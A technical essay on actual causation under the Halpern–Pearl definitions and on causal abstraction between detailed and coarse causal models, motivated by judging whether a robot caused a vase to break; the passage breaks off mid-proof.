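# Actual causes under causal abstraction: whether verdicts carry over between detailed world models and human concepts

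## Actual causes and the models that decide them

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about, such as a particular drought and the famine that followed from it. The leading definitions use a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Causal abstraction is the study of how a detailed causal model relates to a coarser model of the same system. Both subjects are relevant when people state a causal requirement in everyday concepts and a machine predicts the world using quite different ones.

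A robot might be given the requirement "the robot must not cause the vase to break". The person who wrote it has a few everyday variables in mind, such as whether the robot bumped the shelf and whether the vase broke. The robot predicts its surroundings with a model that contains only positions, forces and pixel values, with no variable for the vase or for breaking. If the vase breaks, a definition of actual cause gives a verdict on each model, and nothing so far guarantees that the two verdicts agree. It is therefore unclear which model should be used to judge whether the robot violated the requirement.

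The requirement concerns one particular breakage. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, with claims of actual causation, such as that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) makes the same distinction between the general claim that drowsy driving causes crashes and the claim that a particular drought caused a particular famine. A general claim doesn't settle what caused a particular event. Even if bumping shelves breaks vases and this shelf was bumped, the cat may have smashed the vase an hour earlier.

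### Equations, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, introduce the idea with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns; each is otherwise 0. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation for F is F = max(L, MD); if the fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so L and MD determine F, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

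The causes of the lightning and of the arsonist's actions are outside the model. A context assigns values to these outside factors. Here it is a pair (i, j), where i determines L and j determines MD. As long as the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every variable. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match and the forest burns.

An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves all other equations unchanged. To stop the arsonist, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0. With F = max(L, MD) and the context (1, 1), the forest still burns, because L is still 1. Setting only L to 0 doesn't prevent the fire either, but setting both to 0 does. With F = min(L, MD), either intervention alone would have prevented it.

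Halpern and Pearl (2001) argue in *Causes and Explanations* that defining causes by means of a causal model is not circular, because the model's equations contain only generic knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires. The equation F = max(L, MD), for example, is the same whether or not any forest ever burned. The definition uses this generic knowledge to decide whether something caused a particular fire on a particular date.

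Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once someone has chosen a model's variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and one can in principle check them by intervening. But there need not be an objectively right set of variables, so they conclude that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective. In the vase example, the person and the robot could both have correct equations for the variables they chose and still disagree about what caused what.

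### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails for the forest fire with two sufficient sources, a match and lightning. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so by this test neither caused the fire.

Halpern and Pearl repaired the test in 2001 and again in 2005, and Halpern simplified the repair in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) observes that a universal definition of actual causality has proved elusive, and that the Halpern–Pearl family remains the most influential. The 2015 version, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, has three conditions. In a model M with context u, the event X = x is an actual cause of the effect φ when all of these hold:

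- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happen in M under u.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no strict subset of the variables in X passes AC2.

X may be one variable or several, so a cause may be a conjunction of events. The formula in AC2 means that, in M under u, φ is false if one sets X to x′ and holds W at w. The variables in W, held at their actual values, are the witness. (Halpern's use of the word also includes x′.) With an empty witness, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause. A non-empty witness lets one hold fixed parts of what actually happened, and only those, while changing the candidate. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes a cause as a but-for cause conditional on some true fact.

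AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire, even though the sneeze had nothing to do with it.

In the forest example, if the fire needs both the lightning and the match, each is a but-for cause and therefore a cause. If either suffices, neither is a cause on its own. Setting L to 0 leaves F at 1, because MD is 1 whether we hold it at its actual value or let it follow its equation. Setting both L and MD to 0 removes the fire, and setting only one of them to 0 does not, so the cause is the conjunction "lightning struck and the match fell". Halpern calls each conjunct part of a cause, and notes that the things people call causes in natural language often correspond to these parts.

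Not everyone likes this result. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) considers two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and takes the intuitive verdict to be that each throw by itself is a cause. A rival definition by Andreas and Günther, which the paper examines, gives that verdict. So do the 2001 and 2005 versions, because they also allow setting other variables to values they did not have, subject to a further condition. Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. The distinction between a cause and part of a cause matters when drafting requirements for a robot. Under the modified definition, "must not cause" excuses the robot whenever something else would have sufficed at the same moment, while "must not be part of a cause" does not.

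### Two children and a bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

A first model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). It has the same structure as the forest fire model. If ST is set to 0, the bottle still shatters, whether or not BT is held at 1, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The modified definition therefore counts the two throws together as a cause, but neither throw alone. It cannot single out one throw because the model treats the children alike and doesn't represent whose rock hit the bottle.

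A second model adds two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations become:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

In the context where both throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle shatters. Suzy's throw passes AC2 with BH as the witness, held at its actual value of 0. Setting ST to 0 makes SH 0, and since BH is also 0, BS is 0 and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause on its own. Billy's throw is not a cause. If BT is set to 0, SH is still 1, whether it is held there or follows from Suzy's throw, so the bottle shatters under every witness. Billy's throw is not part of a cause either. Any set of events that includes it and passes AC2 must also include Suzy's throw, Suzy's hit or the shattering itself. Each of those passes AC2 on its own, so AC3 rules out the larger set.

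Both models describe the same events, and in both the bottle shatters exactly when at least one child throws. But in the first model Suzy and Billy are each part of a cause, while in the second Suzy is a cause and Billy is not part of one. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that arguing for one cause over another in such a case requires a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. Lawyers rely on such a variable when they show the court that the bullet entered from the left, where A stood, and not from the right, where B stood.

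Adding variables to a model does not always change its causal verdicts in the same direction. Halpern returns to the forest fire example, in which either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, and adds variables for how the fire came about. In every row of this table, the lightning and the match both occur, and the same combinations of the two would burn the forest.

| Variables added | Equation for the fire | Cause of the fire |
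|---|---|---|
| None | F = L or MD | Lightning and match jointly, neither alone |
| B = match without lightning | F = L or B | Lightning only |
| A = lightning without match; B = match without lightning; C = both | F = A or B or C | Lightning by itself, and match by itself |

Halpern regards this as a merit, because a modeller who includes variables for the mechanism presumably cares about it. This defence is fair when one person builds the model to ask the question. It is weaker for the robot, whose variables are there because they help it predict.

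A poor choice of variables can also rule out a cause that everybody accepts. If a single variable H replaces SH and BH, with H being 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw, because the model cannot represent the case where neither rock hits. The problem arises under the original definition as well as the modified one. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies the original definition to two logically equivalent models of a doorbell, and an event that is a cause in one is not a cause in the other, which adds a variable for an intermediate step.

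McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, calls this model relativity, meaning that different models of one situation may yield different verdicts. Many philosophers, McDonald reports, count one event as a cause of another if at least one apt model yields that verdict, where "apt" means accurate and otherwise suitable for the situation. Some require every apt model to yield it. Others, including Halpern, argue for a particular model as the right one for the case, and some try to write definitions whose verdicts don't vary between models. If the person's model and the robot's are both apt, the first policy gives a verdict against the robot if either model yields one, and the second only if both do.

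Some models are still better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) stresses that no situation has a uniquely correct model, but adds that a model with only ST and BS misses Suzy's role altogether. Engineers usually have to choose a model. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), for instance, explains an autonomous car's failures using one causal model of the system, and its explanations hold relative to that model.

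### The search for a witness

AC2 is met if some witness and some alternative value work, so one successful intervention was enough to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, but ruling out Billy's required checking that every intervention failed. For a single event in the five-variable model, the witness can be any subset of the other four variables, which gives sixteen candidates. With n variables there are 2^(n−1) candidates, which is too many to list when the variables are a thousand pixels. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. One can check a proposed witness quickly, but finding one is in general as hard as any problem whose solutions one can check quickly.

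Many of the interventions in the search create odd situations. In the one used to show that Suzy's throw is a cause, Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws accurately, and Billy's rock fails to hit an intact bottle. The model's equations don't produce this combination in any context.

The verdict also depends on which facts one may hold fixed. The modified definition allows only facts of the form "this variable had this value". Halpern and Pass show that Billy's throw can become a cause if one also allows "either Suzy's rock or Billy's rock did not hit", which is true because Billy's did not. That statement remains true if Billy does not throw and both rocks miss, and the bottle then stays intact. A coarse description often amounts to an either-or statement about finer variables ("the vase is on the shelf" covers many exact positions), so translating a witness from one model to another requires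 care.

Suppose that the robot bumps the shelf and the vase falls, and that a door slams a second later, hard enough to have knocked the vase down by itself. The person's model has three variables (bump, slam, break), and in it the bump is only part of a cause. The robot's model tracks positions and forces from moment to moment, so it includes the fact that the slam never moved the vase. With those facts held fixed, whatever represents the bump in that model may pass the test alone. If "cause" is read strictly, so that being part of a cause is not enough, the bump would then count as a cause in the detailed model but not in the everyday one.

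Call the robot's model the low-level model and the person's the high-level model. With a map that pairs events and interventions in one with counterparts in the other, the problem divides into two questions:

1. If one event is an actual cause of another in the high-level model, does it have a counterpart in the low-level model that is an actual cause there?
2. If one event is an actual cause of another in the low-level model, does it have a counterpart in the high-level model that is an actual cause there?

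An event that is a cause in one model can lose that status in another if the intervention that established it has no counterpart there. An event that failed every test in the first model can also pass in the second if the second offers a new witness. For example, Suzy's throw passes in the five-variable model because one can hold BH at 0, but this test is unavailable in the three-variable model, which has no BH variable.

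## Maps between a low-level and a high-level causal model

Two functions pair events and interventions across the two models. The state map, τ, assigns a high-level state to every complete state of the low-level model. For instance, it might map the positions of all the fragments of a vase to "broken". The intervention map, ω, maps low-level interventions to high-level ones. One can write down almost any pair of functions, so the theory of causal abstraction consists mainly of conditions that the pair must meet for the high-level model to count as a coarser description of the low-level one.

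### Exact transformations

The most permissive of the standard conditions comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their models include a probability for each context, so each intervention i results in a probability distribution over the model's states. Write P_L[i] for that distribution in the low-level model and P_H[i] for the one in the high-level model. Each model also has a set of allowed interventions, which are the ones over which the two models must agree. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

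τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)]

On the left, the probability of a high-level state is the total probability of all the low-level states that τ maps to it.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe the equation as two routes to the same result and illustrate it with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, each advertisement and the total in favour. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and replaces the overall total with which side won.

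If the campaign runs the first advertisement, we can calculate the probabilities of the group totals and the winner in two ways. We can intervene in the low-level model, calculate the probability of every pattern of 99 votes, and add up the probabilities of the patterns with the same group totals and winner. Or we can intervene on the advertisement in the high-level model and read off the probabilities directly. The transformation is exact because both methods give the same answer for every choice of advertisements.

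The example depends on allowing interventions only on the advertisements. If someone could set voter 3's vote to "for", it would be unclear which high-level intervention corresponds to this, because the vote is only one of 33 in a group total.

Rubenstein and colleagues require ω to be surjective, so that every allowed high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart. It must also preserve order, meaning that if a low-level intervention j does everything that i does and more, then ω(j) must include everything in ω(i). They illustrate the need for this second condition with a high-level variable Y that stands for the sum X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step adds to the first in the low-level model, but in the high-level model it would mean setting Y to 0 after already setting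 it to 1. Actual causation needs this ordering because condition AC2 involves changing the candidate cause and then adding to that intervention by holding a witness fixed.

Many natural coarsenings fail the equation. Rubenstein and colleagues give research on cholesterol and heart disease as an example. Researchers used to treat total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but diet experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it was harmful. On the current view, low-density cholesterol is harmful and high-density cholesterol is protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so the total has no single effect on the heart. A model that replaces the two with their total therefore cannot be an exact transformation of the model that includes both.

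Adding or averaging variables works if they all have the same total effect. Suppose there are n variables W and m variables Z, where each Z is a weighted sum of the Ws plus noise. If each W's weights sum to the same number a across all the Zs, then the average of the Zs is an/m times the average of the Ws, plus average noise, regardless of which Ws are high. The two-variable model of the averages is then an exact transformation of the detailed model, provided that the allowed interventions set all the Ws, all the Zs, or both.

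### Equal distributions, different causes

Rubenstein and colleagues say that they have not discussed counterfactual reasoning. Exactness does not guarantee that the low-level and high-level models agree on counterfactuals, as a derivation with two variables can show.

A staircase lamp has a switch downstairs and another upstairs. Let X be 1 if the downstairs switch is up, U be 1 if the upstairs switch is up, and Y be 1 if the lamp is lit. U is an outside factor that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and X depends on a separate outside factor. In the low-level model, the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up, so Y = X xor U. In the high-level model, the lamp is connected only to the upstairs switch, so Y = U. Both maps are the identity, and every intervention is allowed.

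| Upstairs switch U | Low level: Y if X = 0 | Low level: Y if X = 1 | High level: Y if X = 0 | High level: Y if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column for Y has one 0 and one 1, so in both models the lamp is lit with probability one half however anyone sets the downstairs switch. If nobody intervenes, X and Y are independent in both models, and setting Y has no effect on X in either. The two models therefore have the same interventional distributions, and each is an exact transformation of the other.

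Suppose the downstairs switch is up and the lamp is lit, so X = 1 and Y = 1. In the low-level model, U must be 0, and setting X to 0 would turn the lamp off, so X = 1 is a but-for cause of the light. In the high-level model, U must be 1, and the lamp stays lit whatever the value of X. The only variable left to serve as a witness is Y, and holding Y at 1 keeps the lamp on, so X = 1 is not a cause.

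These models have the same variables, so the disagreement does not come from coarsening. If the upstairs switch is out of sight, no number of trials with the downstairs switch will show which model is right. The interventional distributions depend only on the columns of the table, whereas AC2 compares what happened with what would have happened in the same context, within a single row. Halpern and Pass restate the definition for structures of possible states instead of causal models, which makes its dependence on single cases plain. They rely on an earlier theorem, which does not involve probabilities, that a suitably matched structure makes true exactly the same counterfactual statements as a loop-free causal model in a given context.

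Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe the general pattern using Pearl's causal hierarchy. Its layers are observational ("seeing"), interventional ("doing") and counterfactual ("imagining"), and the facts at one layer generally don't settle the facts at the layer above. In the lamp example, two models match at the interventional layer but differ at the counterfactual layer. Xia and Bareinboim give an example where the models match at the observational layer but differ at the interventional layer. A cancer drug comes in two doses and helps only patients from wealthy backgrounds, who are also more likely to take both doses. A high-level model that merges the doses into one treatment variable and leaves out wealth matches all the observational probabilities, including a recovery rate of about 0.853 among patients who took both doses. If everyone had to take both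 doses, the low-level model gives a recovery rate of 0.5, while the high-level model still gives 0.853.

### Uniform transformations

Beckers and Halpern object to exact transformations for a different reason, which is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide any difference between two models. For example, a model of a forest fire and a model of a bank may have nothing in common. Suppose the only intervention allowed is the empty one, which changes nothing, and one context in each model has probability 1. The state map can then send every state of one model to the single state that actually occurs in the other. Both routes end in the same state with certainty, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

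Their first repair is the uniform transformation, which requires that for every probability distribution over the low-level contexts, some distribution over the high-level contexts makes the transformation exact. The two lamps fail this requirement. If U is 0 for certain, the low-level lamp goes on and off with the downstairs switch, and no distribution over the upstairs switch makes the high-level lamp do the same. Beckers and Halpern write that their pair of unrelated models fails too, but with the state maps just described, the pair passes. Every state of the fire model maps to the one actual state of the bank, whatever the distribution over the fire model's contexts, and the bank model can give probability 1 to the context that produces that state. Ruling out such a pair requires a further condition on τ.

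Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation is equivalent to the existence of a map between contexts. Write M(u, i) for the state that results in model M when one makes intervention i in context u. The high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one exactly when some function τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts satisfies

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every low-level context u and every allowed intervention i. To see why such a function must exist, put all the probability on a single context u. Each allowed intervention then has one certain outcome, and the high-level distribution has to give probability 1 to the contexts that reproduce it. If there are countably many interventions, as the proof assumes, at least one high-level context reproduces all the outcomes together, and that is the context to pair with u.

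The theorem replaces a condition on distributions with one on single cases. Each low-level context has a high-level counterpart in which every allowed intervention has the same outcome, so any AC2 test that uses only allowed interventions gives the same result in both models, as long as ω pairs the right interventions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) likewise requires the two models to agree for every setting of the outside factors, and derives a measure of error from that requirement. The weaker condition on distributions still appears in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), which defines exact transformations between probabilistic models as part of its background theory. A high-level model that meets only the weaker condition could predict every allowed experiment correctly and still give the wrong causes.

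### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

A uniform transformation leaves the choice of ω open, and a bad choice can pair interventions that have little to do with each other. Beckers and Halpern's example has two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In the copying model, X₂ = X₁. In the independent model, each variable depends only on its own outside factor. The copying model allows only interventions that set X₁ to some value x, and the independent model allows only those that set both variables to the same value x. Let ω pair "set X₁ to x" with "set both to x", and let τ be the identity. The paired interventions both leave X₁ and X₂ at x, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

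The two models differ in their actual causes. If both variables are 1, then X₁ = 1 is a but-for cause of X₂ = 1 in the copying model but has no effect on it in the independent model. Requiring the models to match when nobody intervenes doesn't remove this difference. If we add the empty intervention to both sets of interventions, the independent model is still a uniform transformation of the copying model, because we can pair each context of the copying model with a context of the independent model in which both variables have matching values.

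Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map, ω_τ, from τ. For a low-level intervention X ← x, they apply τ to every low-level state in which X has the value x, including states that the equations would never produce. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which Y has the value y, then ω_τ maps X ← x to Y ← y. If no high-level intervention fits, ω_τ is undefined for X ← x.

In the election, suppose we set all 33 votes in the first group so that 20 are in favour. The low-level states with these votes map to all the high-level states in which the first group's total is 20, so the counterpart is "set the first total to 20". If we set only voter 3's vote to "for", the first total can be anything from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention rules out a total of 0 while leaving the others possible, so the derived map is undefined here. This explains why Beckers and Halpern had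 trouble finding a counterpart for this intervention. In the example with the copying model, τ is the identity, so ω_τ is the identity too, which rules out pairing a change to one variable with a change to two.

A uniform transformation can still turn a model into a more detailed one. Beckers and Halpern show this by adding a master variable to an arbitrary model. When it is 1, everything works as before, and when it is 0, the other variables behave in some arbitrary way. The state map τ always sets the master variable to 1. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, even though its states with the master variable at 0 have no counterpart in the original. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern require τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state describes at least one low-level state. This also rules out the maps between the fire and the bank, each of which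 reaches only a single state.

Together, these repairs define τ-abstraction. The definition requires that the state map τ be surjective, that some surjective context map τ_U satisfy the equation above with ω_τ in place of ω, and that the allowed high-level interventions be exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones. It uses no probabilities and does not require choosing an intervention map.

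### Strong abstraction and the energy of a falling object

The modeler still has to choose the allowed interventions, and that choice can conceal a great deal. A search for a witness to actual causation may use any intervention in the model, so it would be better not to have this choice. Strong abstraction removes it by requiring that every high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart and that the models agree on every low-level intervention for which ω_τ is defined.

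Beckers and Halpern use an object in the earth's gravitational field to show how demanding this is. The low-level variables are its velocity v, height h and mass m. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, K = ½mv², and its potential energy, P = 9.81mh. Both models are simple because no variable in either depends on another in the same model.

If velocity v and height h can take any value, an object of mass 2 can have any combination of kinetic and potential energy, so the derived map pairs the intervention "set the mass to 2" with the empty intervention. An object with mass 1, velocity 1 and height 1 has kinetic energy K = 0.5 and potential energy P = 9.81. Setting its mass to 2 doubles these to 1 and 19.62, but the empty intervention leaves them unchanged in the high-level model. The same context would have to give both K = 0.5 and K = 1 under the same high-level intervention, so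 the high-level model is not a strong abstraction of the low-level one.

Setting the velocity along with the mass doesn't help. This fixes the kinetic energy K, but the potential energy P could still take any value because the height isn't set, so the derived map pairs the intervention with one on K alone. But the object's actual height hasn't changed, so increasing its mass also increases P.

Beckers and Halpern restore a τ-abstraction by allowing only the empty intervention and those that set velocity, height and mass all at once. They argue that the resulting model is sensible and useful, but it cannot be used to work out what would have happened if only the mass had been different. Both energies depend on mass, and everyday concepts often share a quantity in this way. For example, the weight of a loaded trolley affects both how hard it is to stop and how much damage it does. A change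 to the shared quantity then has no proper counterpart in the everyday model. In another of their examples, two high-level variables count the black pixels in overlapping halves of an image. This fails for the related reason that no low-level intervention sets one count and leaves the other entirely free.

### Constructive abstraction and the dropped middle variable

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable, and each block alone determines the value of its high-level variable. High-level variables therefore never share low-level variables. The high-level model may also ignore a leftover block of variables. In the election, a group's 33 votes form the block for its total. Beckers and Halpern suspect that this will be the most common kind of abstraction in practice, and *Causal and Compositional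 Abstraction* (2026) describes it as central and perhaps paradigmatic.

The leftover block seems harmless, since people often leave out intermediate steps. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable is an exact transformation if no other variable depends on it, or if the model has no loops and no allowed intervention touches the variable. Not all of their examples are constructive abstractions if we apply Beckers and Halpern's definition literally, although Beckers and Halpern write that they all are.

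In a chain C → D → E where D copies C and E copies D, dropping D leaves a high-level model with only C and E, where E = C. Low-level states with D = 0 can have any values of C and E, so the derived map ω_τ pairs setting D to 0 with doing nothing. But in the context where C is 1, setting D to 0 makes E 0 in the low-level model, while E stays at 1 in the high-level model. The models give different values of E under an intervention for which ω_τ is defined, so the abstraction is not strong and hence not constructive. Dropping a variable at the end of a chain doesn't cause this problem, because setting that variable changes nothing that the high-level model keeps.

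*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) runs into the same difficulty. Its example is a model that computes the larger of two positive numbers through three intermediate variables. One is the sum of the inputs, and the output is half the total of all three. The paper drops the sum, merges the other two variables, and calls the result a constructive abstraction. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting the sum to 5 changes the output to 2.5. The paper's intervention map, which is also derived, pairs this change with no intervention in the high-level model, where the output is still 1.

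These papers presumably all assume that nobody intervenes on a dropped variable. Removing such interventions from the allowed set makes the assumption explicit. In the chain, the result is a τ-abstraction that still covers every high-level intervention. Dropping the middle variable loses nothing for predicting the effects of actions on C, but it may be a serious problem for actual causation, because a witness often needs the dropped middle variables. For example, dropping the two variables that record whose rock hit turns the five-variable model of Suzy, Billy and the bottle into the three-variable one, which removes the witness for Suzy's throw.

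### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured, but did not prove, that a strong abstraction is always constructive, perhaps with a few minor technical conditions. If the conjecture is true, whenever a high-level model respects every intervention, its concepts must correspond to separate blocks of low-level variables.

In the LessWrong post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth argued that the conjecture was probably wrong. The first counterexample he proposed was a fluid made of colliding particles. A low-level model can track the position and momentum of each particle, while a fluid model tracks the density of mass and momentum at each place. Particles move from place to place, so no fixed block of particle variables determines the density at a given place. Wentworth later withdrew the example because it turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. A commenter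 researching the area had also expected the conjecture to be obviously false, but every counterexample the commenter tried either was not strong or contained loops.

Wentworth then offered a second example, in which the low-level model scrambles a set of variables and the high-level model has them unscrambled. Wentworth was fairly sure that this was a strong abstraction, but could not rule out that some other state map would make it constructive. The discussion did not resolve the question.

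We can settle that doubt for a small version of the example. Ann and Ben sit in two seats. S is 0 if Ann is on the left and 1 if Ben is. L is 1 if the person on the left wears a hat, and R is 1 if the person on the right does. The outside factors determine who sits where and which of the two wears a hat. The high-level model has one variable for Ann's hat and one for Ben's, and τ computes their values from S, L and R.

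Changing only the seating corresponds to the empty high-level intervention, as it should, because people take their hats with them. Fixing Ann on the left and putting a hat on the person there corresponds to putting a hat on Ann. Putting a hat on whoever is on the left, without fixing the seating, guarantees only that at least one person wears a hat, so ω_τ is undefined for that intervention. Checking the remaining interventions in the same way confirms that this is a strong abstraction. The abstraction isn't constructive under τ, because Ann's and Ben's variables each depend on all three low-level variables.

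No other state map makes it constructive either. At most one block can contain S, so at least one high-level variable would have to depend on L and R alone. Changing the seating must not affect that variable, so it has to be symmetric in L and R, like "somebody wears a hat". But if only the person on the left has a hat, setting L to 0 makes "somebody wears a hat" false, even though the derived map pairs that intervention with doing nothing. The other symmetric variables ("both wear a hat", "exactly one does", and their negations) fail in a similar way.

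So the conjecture is false without some technical condition. Beckers and Halpern allowed for such conditions without specifying them, and which ones would suffice appears to be an open question. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves a special case, that strong abstractions are constructive when both models and the state map are linear and no causal paths cancel each other out.

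A vase moving across the robot's camera view occupies different pixels over time, just as Ann can sit in either seat in the hats example. A fixed block of pixels therefore can't represent the vase, and a robot whose variables are pixels may need an abstraction that is not constructive. Rewriting the low-level model in terms of objects would remove the problem, but that requires already having the person's concepts.

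### What later frameworks changed

Later papers mostly keep the idea of two routes but change the details. For instance, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restates Beckers and Halpern's definitions with the allowed interventions as an explicit part of each model, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows the results of the two routes to differ by a measured distance.

Geiger and colleagues leave out probabilities and make two changes. First, the state map may be partial, so some low-level states, such as an arrangement of pixels that depicts no possible scene, can have no high-level counterpart. Second, interventions may edit an equation instead of replacing it with a constant. Suppose a low-level variable holds the number 472 and the high-level variables are its digits. An ordinary intervention sets the whole number, but an edit can change the middle digit and leave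 the original equation to determine the others. Several high-level variables can therefore share one low-level variable and still change separately.

They also show that any division into blocks amounts to three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Merging values can leave a model without a unique solution, even when there are only two variables. In their example, X is 0 or 1, and Y = X + 2. If one merges both values of X, Y can still be 2 or 3 but its only cause no longer varies, so the coarse model has two solutions where the original has one.

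Another repair, suggested by the table for the staircase lamp, is to compare the probabilities of whole rows. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) defines abstraction this way, requiring the state map to carry the low-level model's entire counterfactual distribution to that of the high-level model. This distribution gives the joint probabilities of what would happen in the same case under every intervention. The results for X = 0 and X = 1 always differ in the low-level lamp model but are always equal in the high-level one. The joint distributions therefore differ, even though each result on its own has probability one half in both models, so the definition correctly excludes this pair of models.

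Ibeling and Icard also found that a constructive coarsening can produce a model that no structural causal model represents. They work with Rubin causal models, which list the outcomes of interventions directly and need not derive them from equations. In a version of their example, a patient took the standard dose of a drug and is alive. The detailed model records that a double dose would have killed the patient, but not what would happen if an intervention set the dose to standard. Merging the two doses into "took the drug" gives a coarse model in which the patient took the drug and is alive, but would have died if an intervention had made the patient take it.

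In a structural causal model, holding a variable at the value it already has changes nothing. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition relies on this principle to attribute any change in the effect to the candidate cause rather than to the witness variables held at their actual values. The coarse drug model violates the principle, because holding "took the drug" at its actual value is enough to kill the patient. A test for actual causes could then count any other variable changed at the same time as a cause of the death. Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin causal model, including those that violate the principle, is a constructive abstraction of one that some structural causal model represents, so missing detail can always explain such violations.

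If the detailed model also records that the patient survives when the dose is set to standard, the coarse model has no consistent answer, because taking the drug would have to leave the patient both alive and dead. Ibeling and Icard note that merging versions is safe when they make no difference to the outcome, for example if 300, 400, 500 and 600 milligrams of aspirin all have the same effect on a given person.

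Xia and Bareinboim make merging more explicit by building τ from clusters of variables and clusters of values. In their nutritional example, carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) form one cluster, and calories are 4C + 9F + 4P. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both come to 20 calories, so they share a cluster of values. The high-level model can therefore express the probability that the dish has 20 calories, but not the probability that C = 5. They also assess abstraction separately for each question, so the high-level model counts as an abstraction of the low-level one only for the quantities on which the two agree. Agreement on all observational quantities, as in the cancer study, does not extend to interventions. Actual causation would require agreement at the counterfactual layer.

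*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) studies cases where merging loses information that matters. If τ maps two low-level interventions to the same high-level one, but the low-level model behaves differently under each, the high-level model cannot be consistent with both. Total cholesterol is an example, and so are calories if the body responds differently to carbohydrate and protein.

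Requirements in everyday words often merge cases in this way. "The robot bumped the shelf" covers both a light touch and a hard knock, and in the same context the knock may topple the vase when the touch would not. A high-level model with only "bump" and "break" then cannot agree with the robot's model on every bump, even if whoever wrote the requirement had a clear case in mind.

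## High-level causes looked for in the low-level model

A person thinking in terms of a few everyday variables judges that the bump caused the break. The robot's model supports that verdict only if some event in it is an actual cause of whatever represents the break there. It follows from the definitions that such an event always exists if the person's model is a constructive abstraction of the robot's. If the two models are more loosely related, a high-level cause may have no corresponding cause in the robot's model.

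### Carrying a cause down

Let the high-level model M_H be a constructive abstraction of the low-level model M_L. Suppose that Y = y is an actual cause of the effect φ in the high-level context τ_U(u) that matches a low-level context u. By AC2, there are a contrast value y′ and a witness W, with actual values w, such that φ becomes false when we set Y to y′ and hold W at w. Write Z_Y for the block of Y and Z_W for the blocks of the witness variables.

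1. The derived map pairs doing nothing with doing nothing, so the two models agree about what actually happened. The actual values of Z_W, written z_W, therefore map to w. The translated effect, which holds in exactly the low-level states that τ maps to states where φ holds, is also true.
2. Because τ is surjective, some values z′ of the block Z_Y map to y′.
3. Set Z_Y to z′ and hold Z_W at z_W. Every other high-level variable has a block of its own and can still take any value, so the derived map pairs this intervention with "set Y to y′ and hold W at w".
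4. The models agree on every pair of interventions that the derived map makes, so

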